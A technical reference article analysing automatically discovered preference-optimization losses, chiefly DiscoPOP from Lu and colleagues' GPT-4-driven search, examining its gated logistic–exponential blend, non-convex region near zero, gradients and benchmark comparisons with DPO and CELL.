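# Reading the shapes of automatically discovered preference losses after the fact

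## Preference losses as curves, and how a search produced new ones

Preference optimization is a stage of training that steers a language model towards the answers people prefer. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a rater's choice between them. A loss function assigns each pair a number, and training adjusts the model to lower the average. In the best-known methods, that number depends on a single quantity per pair, so the loss can be plotted as one curve.

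Researchers derived most of these curves from a statistical model of how people choose or from an older method of classification. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, instead had GPT-4 write loss functions as code, trained a model with each one, and only afterwards examined the good ones to work out why they might be good. The loss they singled out, DiscoPOP, has a dip and a hump close to the point where training starts, and nobody had asked for either. Explaining such a loss after the search, from its formula, its plots or its training data, is called post hoc analysis.

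### From a pair of responses to one number

Training begins with a model that can already follow instructions. A frozen copy of it, the reference model, serves as the yardstick. Both models assign a probability to any given response, and the comparison uses the logarithms of those probabilities. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the log-ratio difference is

ρ = [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)].

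The two models start out identical, so ρ is initially zero for every pair. It grows as the model being trained comes to favour the chosen response more than the reference model does.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, so it favours the rejected response by 5. After some training, the figures are −112 and −117. The chosen response has gained 8 and the rejected one has lost 2, so ρ is 10. But ρ would also be 10 if the figures had moved to −130 and −135, where the chosen response has lost 10 and the rejected one 20. A loss that depends only on ρ has the same value in both cases, although the chosen response becomes more likely in the first and less likely in the second. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive ρ does not guarantee that the trained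 model gives the chosen response the higher probability, since the reference model may have favoured the rejected one by more than ρ.

The loss curve takes as its input not ρ itself but βρ, the scaled margin, where β is a constant that the experimenter picks. Its origin lies in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There one first trains a reward model r that scores responses, and then trains the language model to maximise

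average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, so a large β keeps the two close. In the known solution to this problem, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's cancels this term and leaves βρ.

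Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues combined this step with the Bradley–Terry model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023). In that 1952 model of paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ(reward difference), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped sigmoid function. Maximising the probability of the observed choices then means minimising −log σ(βρ), which equals log(1 + exp(−βρ)). This replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning with an ordinary supervised problem that has a logistic loss.

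The logistic curve has solid statistical backing. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as predicting which response the rater chose, and apply standard results on the logistic loss. With a sufficiently flexible predictor, the loss is lowest when βρ equals the log-odds of the preference. If nine raters in ten would choose the first response, for example, the ideal scaled margin is log 9, about 2.2. Reaching that minimum also maximises accuracy, the share of pairs on which ρ has the right sign. When the loss is above its minimum, accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. This bound is loose, since an excess of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. They also show that if real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry form, a larger model does not remove the resulting error.

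The curve does not have to be logistic, however. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote the loss as the average of f(βρ), where f can be any of a large family of functions borrowed from binary classification. DPO's logistic loss is one choice of f. Lu and colleagues ran their search within this framework.

### The slope of the curve is the weight of the pair

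Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in proportion to the derivative of the loss. For one pair, the chain rule gives

gradient of f(βρ) = β · f′(βρ) · (gradient of ρ).

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of ρ is the gradient of log π(chosen) minus the gradient of log π(rejected). This difference depends on the two responses and gives the direction of the update. The curve contributes only f′(βρ), its slope at the pair's current value of βρ. A steep negative slope strongly increases the margin, a slope of zero means the pair currently has no influence, and a positive slope reduces the margin.

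The shape of f determines how much one pair counts compared with another. The curve's height has no effect, because adding 5 to a loss everywhere leaves every update unchanged, so one loss sitting below another on a plot is no reason to prefer it. Overall steepness has little effect with AdamW, the optimizer that Lu and colleagues used. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which nearly cancels the effect of doubling a loss everywhere.

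Under the logistic loss, each pair's weight is σ(−βρ), which is large for pairs the model still ranks wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, which amounts to replacing the curve with a straight line, and found that the language model can degenerate.

### Four standard curves

Three hand-made losses were already used as preference losses when the search began, and a fourth was well known from classification. The figures in the table are this reference's own calculations from the formulas, where x is βρ.

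| Loss | Formula | Value at −1, 0, 1 | Slope at −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−x)) | 1.31, 0.69, 0.31 | −0.73, −0.50, −0.27 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − x) | 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1, corner |
| Squared (IPO) | (x − 1)² | 4, 1, 0 | −4, −2, 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−x) | 2.72, 1, 0.37 | −2.72, −1, −0.37 |

The logistic curve comes down from the left almost as a straight line of slope −1, bends gently around zero, and flattens towards the axis without touching it. A pair at −1 gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a pair at 1. The exponential curve flattens in much the same way on the right, but on the left it climbs ever faster: the same two pairs differ by a factor of e², about 7.4, and a single pair at −5 has a weight of 148. A few badly ranked or mislabelled pairs can dominate the update. (It is the loss behind AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s, and Tang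 and colleagues knew of no preference method that used it.)

The hinge loss consists of two straight lines that meet at 1. It pushes all pairs below 1 equally and does not push pairs above 1. It comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) brought it to language models.

The squared loss is a parabola with its bottom at 1, so a pair that overshoots gets pushed back. It comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues objected to the assumption that a single reward per response can stand in for pairwise preferences. Their method, IPO, sets a fixed target for ρ. In the version that Lu and colleagues later gave to GPT-4, the target is 1/(2β), or 10 when β is 0.05; the simpler form in the table would put it at 20. *Preference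 Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model trained to zero IPO loss can still rank a pair wrongly, because the fixed target may be too small to overcome the reference model's initial lean. In the example above, a target of 10 would overcome a lean of 5 but not a lean of 30.

Tang and colleagues also worked out what the curve implies for how far the model drifts from the reference. Near zero, any smooth loss looks like

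f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·βρ + ½·f″(0)·β²ρ².

The term in ρ raises the margin, the term in ρ² penalises movement in either direction, and the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| sets the balance between them. That ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for both the squared and exponential losses (again calculated from the formulas), which would suggest that the squared and exponential losses need similar values of β. But in the summarization experiments, the squared loss did best at a β of about 1, while the exponential and logistic losses did best nearer 10. The curves' behaviour far from zero seems to account for this, since the squared loss eventually pushes the margin back down and the other two always push it up. Even for a very simple curve, the shape at zero can mislead about which β will work best.

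With β tuned for each loss, the differences mostly vanished. The curves of quality against KL divergence looked alike, and the variants performed about equally when a PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries. Choosing β mattered more than choosing f. The result is from early 2024 and covers a single task, and none of the losses compared had a hump in its curve, but it is a reason to start out sceptical of any claim that an unusual shape brings a large gain.

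### Why people made them convex

A function is convex if its slope never decreases from left to right. For a preference loss, this means that as a pair's margin improves, the push on that pair can weaken, stop or reverse, but it can never get stronger. All four curves in the table are convex.

The habit comes from classification, where the goal is to minimise the number of mistakes, counting a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is a step function, flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope gives an optimizer no direction to move in. Statisticians replaced it with convex curves that slope downwards across the jump, because a convex problem has no local minimum above the global one where an optimizer can get stuck, and because the theory is tidy. Tang and colleagues also require f′(0) to be negative, so that the first update moves the margin in the right direction.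 For convex losses, this condition is closely tied to the guarantee that the minimiser predicts the majority preference.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. The curve is convex in βρ, but βρ is a very complicated function of billions of parameters, and the training problem is non-convex whatever f one picks. Convexity in βρ therefore doesn't guarantee that training avoids false minima. It does still mean that better-ranked pairs never get more weight than worse-ranked ones.

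Some losses were already non-convex before the search. Tang and colleagues include the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(βρ))², in a table of convex losses, but it levels off at 1 for very negative margins and is concave below βρ = −0.69 (calculated from its second derivative). Its designers wanted the flat left tail because it makes the loss robust to outliers. KTO, a 2024 preference loss modelled on the psychology of gains and losses, uses a sigmoid and also levels off. Both curves only ever go down, though, which makes them less strange than a curve that turns upwards and then down again.

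### The 2024 search

Lu and colleagues argued that hand-made losses are limited by their makers' ingenuity, and that much of the space of possible loss functions remained unexplored. The work was partly a project of the company Sakana AI, whose 2026 page *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists it first among the company's research on self-improving AI. The procedure is a fairly simple loop.

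1. The instructions asked GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher testing loss functions, to be creative, and to draw on the literature on binary classification. They also fixed β at 0.05. GPT-4 had to return a short rationale, a name and a piece of Python code.
2. The first message supplied four known losses as code, each with the score it had earned: logistic (7.8875), hinge (7.88125), squared (7.84) and KTO.
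3. GPT-4 proposed a new function. Its inputs were the four log-probabilities that make up ρ, and its output was one loss value per pair. A set of automatic tests checked the code, and if it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
4. The researchers trained a model with the new loss. They always started from the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already tuned to follow instructions, and gave it two passes over a preference dataset called Argilla DPO Mix 7K. The learning rate and the other settings stayed the same throughout. One run took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs.
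5. They scored the result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10.
6. The score went back into the conversation with a request for the next proposal.

They evaluated about 100 functions in this way, which comes to some 50 hours of training on one eight-GPU machine.

The scores help GPT-4 propose better losses. In a smaller version of the experiment, on image classification, withholding them led to worse losses and fewer improvements over time. Lu and colleagues plot one of the preference runs, in which the best loss so far was first a smoothed hinge, then a loss combining an exponential with a logarithm, then an equal mix of exponential and logistic, and finally a mix whose proportions shift with the data. Most proposals were not improvements. The paper includes the full log of another run, in which four of the 18 proposals did not pass the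 tests, thirteen scored below the plain logistic loss, and one beat it.

The winning margins were also small. DPO scored 7.888 and DiscoPOP 7.916, a lead of about four and a half points in total over 160 grades (80 questions with two graded answers each). Hugging Face's own DPO model, trained with the same logistic loss, scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed by nearly three times as much. A search guided by scores this noisy can find good losses, but one should not expect every feature of a winning loss to have contributed to its score.

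DiscoPOP had the sixth-highest search score of the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list. They tested all seven on other tasks (single-turn dialogue, summarizing Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews) and say they chose DiscoPOP partly because it did consistently well and partly for its "unconventional properties". Its formula blends the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that depend on the margin. Because this odd shape was part of the reason for selecting it, DiscoPOP is a good subject for study but doesn't represent successful losses in general.

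### Ways of explaining a curve afterwards

A discovered loss is a few lines of code. The easiest way to analyze it is to work out which terms of the formula remain when ρ is zero and when it is very large, positive or negative. The results are exact, but they may apply to margins that no pair ever reaches. Plotting the slope against βρ covers the values in between and shows where pairs gain weight, lose it or get pushed backwards. Lu and colleagues did both, with β at 0.05.

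Neither method shows whether any training pairs fall on the interesting part of the curve. Finding that out requires computing βρ for the real data. Lu and colleagues did this for the film-review task and found that 1.35% of the pairs fell between the bottom of DiscoPOP's dip and the top of its hump. But even a precise count doesn't show whether those pairs affect the finished model.

An ablation can show how one feature of a loss affects the results by changing only that feature, training again and comparing. Lu and colleagues did vary β, but this alters several features of DiscoPOP's curve at once, and they did not train a version with only the hump smoothed away. The closest substitute in their results is the equal mix of logistic and exponential losses from the same search. It combines the same two losses as DiscoPOP and has no hump, but it also differs from DiscoPOP far from zero, so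 a difference in results between the two can't be attributed to the hump alone.

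## The blend of logistic and exponential terms, and what happens at large log-ratio differences

DiscoPOP's blend of the logistic and exponential losses has the formula

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05.

The factor σ(βρ/τ) is the gate. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight on the exponential loss, while the logistic loss has weight 1 − σ(βρ/τ). The gate's temperature, the constant τ, is small, so the gate rises from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of margins.

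The mixture in this loss is set by a sigmoid, so it depends on the sign of ρ as well as its size, and large negative and large positive values get opposite treatment. GPT-4's comment in the code says that the mixture depends on the "log ratio magnitudes", which isn't quite accurate. If the intent was to treat all large differences one way and all small ones another, the formula doesn't do that.

Equation 5 is the correct version of the formula to copy from the paper. In equation 4, Lu and colleagues multiply the logistic term by (σ(βρ/τ) − 1), which flips its sign, and then equate the result with the correct form in equation 5. A loss coded from equation 4 would approach −log(1 + exp(−βρ)) on the far left. It would keep falling as the model ranked a pair worse, so training would push badly ranked pairs further down. The appendix has a different error, using −βρ instead of βρ as the input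 to the exponential loss, which would make that term grow without limit on the right. GPT-4's code matches equation 5, as does the paper's reported loss of 0.878 at the top of the hump (recalculated for this reference). The error in equation 4 remains in the published NeurIPS version.

### The gate from far left to far right

During the search β was also 0.05, so βρ/τ was equal to ρ. (GPT-4's code applied the sigmoid directly to ρ, and the researchers added τ afterwards.) The exponential loss has a share of 0.005% at a ρ of −10, 0.7% at −5, 12% at −2 and exactly 50% at zero, where training starts. Its share rises to 88% at 2, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Almost all of the shift from the logistic to the exponential loss therefore happens between −5 and 5, or between −0.25 and 0.25 in terms of βρ.

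For whole responses, the hump and the dip are a short distance from zero, because ρ adds up log-probabilities over every token. If the model raises the probability of each token in a 200-token chosen response by 2.5% and leaves the rejected response alone, ρ is already about 5. In the film-review task, Lu and colleagues found nearly all the training pairs in the tails, with 92.43% to the right of the hump and 6.22% to the left of the dip. Every pair starts at zero, so this count must come from a model already trained for some time.

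The exponential term adds almost nothing to the loss when the margin is well below zero. Although exp(−βρ) grows quickly there, the gate that multiplies it shrinks much faster. For negative margins the gate is roughly exp(βρ/τ), which is exp(20βρ) when τ is 0.05. Multiplying by exp(−βρ) gives exp(19βρ), which shrinks rapidly as βρ falls. At a βρ of −0.5, the exponential term contributes less than 0.0001 to the loss, while the logistic term contributes 0.97.

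### Does the exponential term stress large differences?

Lu and colleagues say that the exponential term dominates when ρ is large and positive, which "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". They say that when ρ is large and negative, the logistic term dominates and can handle moderate differences well.

Outside the narrow switching range, the gate is practically constant, so DiscoPOP's slope is the slope of whichever loss is switched on. Inside that range, the gate's movement adds another term, which creates the dip and the hump. To the left of the range, the slope is −σ(−βρ), the same as DPO's. To the right, it is −exp(−βρ), which equals DPO's slope multiplied by 1 + exp(−βρ). This factor approaches 1 as the margin grows.

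The table gives slopes calculated for this reference. The last column is for the equal mix of the two losses from the same search, which Lu and colleagues call CELL ("Combined Exponential + Logistic Loss").

| βρ | ρ at β = 0.05 | DiscoPOP | DPO | DiscoPOP ÷ DPO | CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −40 | −0.881 | −0.881 | 1.00 | −4.135 |
| −1 | −20 | −0.731 | −0.731 | 1.00 | −1.725 |
| −0.5 | −10 | −0.622 | −0.622 | 1.00 | −1.136 |
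| 0.5 | 10 | −0.606 | −0.378 | 1.61 | −0.492 |
| 1 | 20 | −0.368 | −0.269 | 1.37 | −0.318 |
| 2 | 40 | −0.135 | −0.119 | 1.14 | −0.127 |
| 3 | 60 | −0.050 | −0.047 | 1.05 | −0.049 |

The exponential term supplies nearly the whole loss on the right, but pairs with larger positive margins still get less weight than pairs with smaller ones, as under DPO. Every pair beyond a βρ of about 0.12 gets more weight than it would under DPO. This surplus is largest just past the non-convex region. DiscoPOP's slope on the right is steepest at a βρ of about 0.24, where it is −0.75 against DPO's −0.44, and the surplus fades from there.

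Relative to other pairs on the right, large margins get less emphasis under DiscoPOP than under DPO. A pair at 0.5 has 4.5 times the weight of a pair at 2 under DiscoPOP, and 3.2 times under DPO. Relative weight probably matters more than absolute weight, since AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in steepness. The difference comes from how quickly each loss's weight declines. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a paper on preference distillation, gives the derivative of DPO's weight as −σ(−βρ)·σ(βρ). Dividing by the weight itself, σ(−βρ), gives a relative rate of decline of σ(βρ), which is one half at zero and climbs towards 1. The exponential loss's weight declines at a relative rate of 1 everywhere, so it falls faster than DPO's at first and at nearly the same relative rate once margins are large.

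An exponential loss emphasises large differences when they are negative, but the gate turns the exponential term off there. The paper's phrase would describe the left half of a plain exponential loss much better than the right half of DiscoPOP.

The DiscoPOP paper's remark about the left tail is correct, although "moderate" is an odd word for a limit in which ρ goes to minus infinity. The logistic slope never gets steeper than −1, so no single pair can get an enormous weight, however badly the model ranks it. Some other preference losses go further and let the gradient vanish on the far left, but DiscoPOP's slope stays close to −1 there.

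### How much the extra push on the right could matter

As a toy example, suppose one pair trains alone under plain gradient descent with very small steps, and the gradient of ρ always has the same size. The margin then moves at a speed equal to the steepness of the loss curve. Going from a βρ of 0.5 to 2 takes 7.24 units of time under DPO and 5.74 under DiscoPOP, about a fifth less. From 2 to 4, the times are nearly the same, at 49.21 and 47.21. On this stretch of the curve, the time saved equals the distance travelled, while the time needed grows exponentially, so DiscoPOP's relative advantage shrinks as the margin grows.

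Theory about simpler models supports the same conclusion. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) classifies losses by how their slope behaves at large positive margins u. It puts the logistic and exponential losses in the same class, with the same constants, because both slopes approach −exp(−u). If a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly and the steps are small, gradient descent on either loss converges in direction to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. This is only an analogy, because a language model is not a linear classifier and preference training stops long before any such limit. Still, it gives no reason to expect much from replacing one right tail with the other.

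The right tail also determines whether the loss limits how large a margin can grow. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses among three responses, starting from equal probabilities. In their data, the first response always beats the second and third, and the second always beats the third. Under the logistic and exponential losses, which keep falling as the margin grows, the probability of the first response approaches 1. The hinge and squared losses keep the model closer to its starting point. IPO's squared loss was meant to prevent the unlimited margin growth that DPO allows. DiscoPOP has an exponential right tail, so it has the same problem as DPO. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are rarely so one-sided, and that losses of the logistic type behave reasonably well in practice.

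In their summarization experiments, the logistic and exponential losses held the model to the reference with similar strength at large values of β. The exponential loss had a slightly higher best win rate than the others, but the researchers said the difference might not be statistically significant.

Both of DiscoPOP's tails are nearly the same as DPO's. On the left, the two agree to within 1% once βρ is below about −0.4. On the right, they converge more slowly, and they differ enough for βρ between roughly 0.2 and 1 to deserve some caution. With β at 0.05, that range covers values of ρ from 4 to 20, and many pairs may pass through it or finish there.

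The shoulder also gives some pairs that the model has already moved in the right direction more weight than pairs it has moved in the wrong direction, which no convex loss can do. A pair at 0.24 gets a weight of 0.75, while a pair at −1, which has moved well in the wrong direction, gets 0.73. Under DPO, the pair at −1 would get about 1.7 times the weight of the other. DiscoPOP is therefore unusual in the middle of the curve and on the slope just to the right of it. It shares its behaviour in the limits, where the published reading starts, with DPO.

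### What happens without the gate: CELL

CELL gives each of the two losses a fixed share of one half:

f(βρ) = 0.5 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + 0.5 · exp(−βρ).

GPT-4 described the mixing coefficient as tunable in its code. CELL is convex because it is an average of two convex curves. At large positive differences, its slope lies halfway between those of DPO and DiscoPOP. At large negative differences, the exponential half makes the slope steepen without limit. CELL gives a pair at −2 32 times the weight of a pair at 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO and 6.5 times under DiscoPOP.

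A steep left tail can make training unstable. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) studied this for linear classifiers in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*. They again assumed perfectly separable data, but allowed steps so large that the loss goes up and down during training, as it often does for neural networks. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size still minimises the logistic loss in the long run, but it can diverge under the exponential loss. The two losses behave alike when the steps are small.

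The slope of the loss determines how much weight an example gets in the update. If one oversized step moves an example to a margin of −5, its weight is just below 1 under the logistic loss but 148 under the exponential loss. A weight of 148 makes the next step far larger, which may disrupt other examples in turn. CELL halves that weight to about 75, which hardly helps, whereas DiscoPOP's gate removes the problem.

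The size of this effect on the actual CELL run is uncertain. AdamW dampens sudden jumps in the gradient, and with β at 0.05, a βρ of −5 requires a ρ of −100. Lu and colleagues' plots comparing their losses cover values of ρ from −10 to 40, and at −10 CELL's weight is only 1.8 times DPO's. Unless a fair number of pairs had ρ well below −10, the danger from CELL's tail was mostly theoretical.

### Scores of the blends

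CELL and DiscoPOP scored almost the same on MT-Bench, the benchmark that guided the search (7.925 and 7.916). Their results differed more on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the trained model's answers to single-turn instructions beat those of a comparison model. Lu and colleagues compared against GPT-4 and the instruction-tuned Gemma model from which training had started.

The search also produced a third blend of logistic and exponential terms, the Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss (DBAQL). It sets the proportions from the variance of ρ within a batch, so all pairs in the batch share the same mixture. The table compares the three blends with the two DPO models. Win rates are percentages, and the ± values are standard errors.

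| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, against the starting model | Reddit summaries, against human-preferred ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO (Hugging Face's model) | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | not listed |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 71.75 ± 1.39 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
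| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 72.06 ± 1.42 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |

DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 is 2.9 points higher than CELL's, about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two results are independent. Its lead against the starting model is 7.5 points, about four standard errors. Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports win rates that correct for length. DiscoPOP leads on these too, with 14.78% to CELL's 12.26% against GPT-4 and 65.18% to 57.48% against the starting model. CELL also scores below both DPO models on all four AlpacaEval measures.

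The evidence that DiscoPOP beats DPO is weaker. Its lead over Lu and colleagues' own DPO model is 2 points against GPT-4 and half a point against the starting model. With the correction for length, the lead against the starting model is 1.8 points, several times the standard error. But the standard errors reflect only the limited number of test questions and leave out the variation from retraining a model. The two DPO models, which share a loss function, differ by 3.5 points on the same measure. On the Reddit summaries, DPO is ahead of DiscoPOP on three of the four measures, though the differences are small.

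Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for preference training, still lists DiscoPOP among the available losses in its *DPO Trainer* documentation. The entry says that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval, but the published results do not fully support the claim about summaries. The list does not include the plain exponential loss, so among the trainer's built-in losses, only DiscoPOP includes the exponential term.

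### What the comparison implies about blending

In their conclusion, Lu and colleagues suggest that a good objective may need to blend logistic and exponential losses, but their results do not support blending in itself. Two of the three blends did worse than plain DPO on AlpacaEval and on most measures of the summarization task. The third, whose gate removes the exponential loss from the entire left side, did well.

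The CELL results fit the explanation that the exponential left tail does the damage and the gate prevents it. But in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the pure exponential loss, which has the steepest left tail of all, matched the logistic loss once they had tuned β. This conflict may not be real, because they tested only summarization and their best values of β were far above 0.05.

DBAQL's result is harder to explain. Its logistic share is σ(variance of ρ), which is 50% when ρ is zero for every pair and 98% at a variance of 4, a standard deviation of 2. For most of training, DBAQL should therefore have been close to a logistic loss with a slightly larger β, and its left tail should have been almost as mild as DPO's. Yet it did about as badly as CELL against the starting model. Either the early phase of training, when the exponential share was still large, had lasting effects, or results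 from single training runs vary enough to produce gaps of this size. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations, as would training a version of CELL without the exponential term when ρ is below zero.

The exponential term may matter in DiscoPOP mainly because its value is higher than the logistic term's. Adding a constant to a loss normally leaves its gradient unchanged, but when a gate shifts weight from one loss to another, any difference between their values contributes to the slope. At βρ = 0, the logistic loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1. As βρ rises through zero, the gate shifts weight from the logistic loss to the exponential loss, and the resulting increase outweighs the downward slope of both, so the blended loss rises.

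## The non-convex region around the starting point

DiscoPOP's loss rises over a short range of ρ around zero. With β at 0.05, as ρ increases, the loss falls to a local minimum of 0.786 at ρ = −2.37, rises to a local maximum of 0.878 at ρ = 1.44, and then falls again. Training starts between the two at ρ = 0, where the loss is 0.847, which is 0.061 above the minimum and 0.032 below the maximum. A pair's loss doesn't drop below the local minimum until its ρ passes about 4.8 (calculated for this reference).

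Lu and colleagues label the positions of these two points as values of βρ, but the numbers fit only ρ. At a βρ of −2.37, the loss would be about 2.46 instead of 0.786. In terms of βρ, the dip is at −0.119 and the hump at 0.072. Taken literally, the labels would put 76 nats of ρ between the two, when the real distance is 3.8. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithms are natural ones.)

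### The slope at zero

Write x for βρ and g for the gate σ(x/τ). Differentiating DiscoPOP's formula with the product rule gives

f′(x) = g′(x) · [exp(−x) − log(1 + exp(−x))] − (1 − g) · σ(−x) − g · exp(−x).

The first term is the slope of the gate multiplied by the difference between the logistic and exponential losses. The last two terms are the slopes of those losses, each weighted by its share of the blend.

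At x = 0 the gate is at one half and rises at a rate of 1/(4τ). The gap between the losses is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. Their own slopes are −1/2 and −1, which average to −3/4. So

f′(0) = (1 − ln 2)/(4τ) − 3/4 = 1.534 − 0.75 ≈ +0.78.

DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. The steepest uphill slope on DiscoPOP's curve is about 0.82, at ρ = −0.3, so training starts very close to where the loss pushes hardest in the wrong direction. The first term dominates only because τ is so small.

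Lu and colleagues describe this feature as "negative gradients at the starting point". The phrase makes sense if "gradient" means the push on the margin, which is the derivative of the loss with its sign reversed. That push is +0.5 for DPO and −0.78 for DiscoPOP. The phrase would be wrong for the derivative itself, which is positive there for DiscoPOP, and a negative derivative would be nothing unusual, since DPO's is negative everywhere. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) similarly treats the size of the gradient as a weight on each pair, and proves that the weight is always positive for its own family of losses. DiscoPOP's weight would be negative between the dip and the hump.

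The positions of the extrema show that the curve rises through zero under any convention. The curve is smooth, with a local minimum just left of zero and its next turning point, a maximum, just right of zero.

### The first update is DPO's in reverse

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so all pairs in the first batch have the same slope, and the batch's gradient is DPO's gradient multiplied by −1.57. AdamW cancels most of the 1.57 but keeps the minus sign. DiscoPOP's first update is therefore almost exactly the reverse of DPO's, and it shifts the model slightly toward the rejected responses.

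If a model were trained on a single pair with very small steps, the pair's margin would fall to −2.37 and stay there. If this happened to every pair in a dataset, the finished model would barely differ from the reference model, and the small difference would be in the wrong direction.

Two measurements show that this did not happen. The DiscoPOP model won 79% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the model it had started from, and in the film-review task Lu and colleagues found 92% of the training pairs to the right of the hump. Neither measurement shows how the pairs got there, because the AlpacaEval result describes the finished model and the count was taken at a single point in time. The model card of the original DiscoPOP run, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma-log_ratio_modulated_loss*, has an empty training results section, so it gives no margins for the early updates either.

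### How the pairs might get out

The uphill stretch is narrow compared with how far margins normally move. The model card *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*, by chrlu, the DiscoPOP paper's first author, reports that a DPO run on the same data ended with an average scaled margin of 1.755 on held-out pairs. At a β of 0.05, that is a ρ of 35. The run took about 105 updates, so the average margin grew by a third of a nat per update. At that pace, moving the 2.4 nats from the start to the bottom of the dip would take about seven updates.

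Training made only two passes over the data, so each pair contributed to two updates and did not slide into the dip through many small updates of its own. Its margin otherwise moved because updates on other pairs changed the shared parameters. The uphill stretch affects a pair directly only if its margin lies there when that pair is used in an update, and by the second pass most margins had probably moved well beyond it.

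This limits the damage but doesn't explain the turnaround. The first few batches consist entirely of pairs near zero, which all push the same way, so something must reverse the average push.

The spread of the margins is one possible explanation. DiscoPOP pushes a pair's margin down only between the dip and the hump. It pushes margins up on both sides of that range, with a slope of −0.51 at ρ = −5 and −0.75 at ρ = 5. Once enough pairs lie outside the range, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones. If the margins are normally distributed, this happens at a standard deviation of about 3 nats, whatever their mean (calculated for this reference).

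The DPO run gives a rough idea of whether margins scatter that much. On the held-out pairs, 76.6% had a positive ρ and the average was 35. For a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 48, or 1.4 times the average. If the same ratio held early in a DiscoPOP run, the standard deviation would be about 3.3 when the average reached the bottom of the dip, just above the 3 needed for the push to reverse. This small excess is not conclusive, because the estimate assumes a bell shape, a constant ratio and similar behaviour under both losses. But it suggests that the dip may be too narrow to hold a whole dataset at once.

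The size of the updates may also explain how pairs get past the dip or the hump, since a large enough step can carry them across it. One failed run supports this. When Lu and colleagues trained on film reviews with β at 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15, and they suggest that the loss was trapped in the dip. At that β the uphill stretch is five times as wide in terms of ρ, so a step of a given size is less likely to cross it. The spread alone would not explain this failure, because if it grew in proportion to the average, it would also be five times as large at the bottom of the dip.

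The stuck model had moved in the direction the initial slope pushes, which fits the trap explanation. But Lu and colleagues report no margins for that run, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The film-review runs also used GPT-2, a much smaller model, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate in the dialogue runs. The count of pairs beyond the hump therefore doesn't show how quickly the 7-billion-parameter model got past it.

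The training schedule probably softened the bad start. According to the model card for Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, each update used 128 pairs and the learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of training, about eleven updates. The first wrong-way updates were therefore small. Logging the average ρ over the first twenty updates would be an easy way to check whether the model really goes backwards before it goes forwards.

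The non-convex region may have affected the trained model. Lu and colleagues compared the training statistics of DPO, SLiC, DiscoPOP and PADLL, another loss from the search. DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning the smallest share with a positive ρ. The dip would explain this if it held some pairs at slightly negative margins and similar held-out pairs ended up there too. But other parts of the curve could also lower the accuracy, and Lu and colleagues take the result only as a sign that accuracy and MT-Bench scores are weakly related.

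### A curriculum or added randomness?

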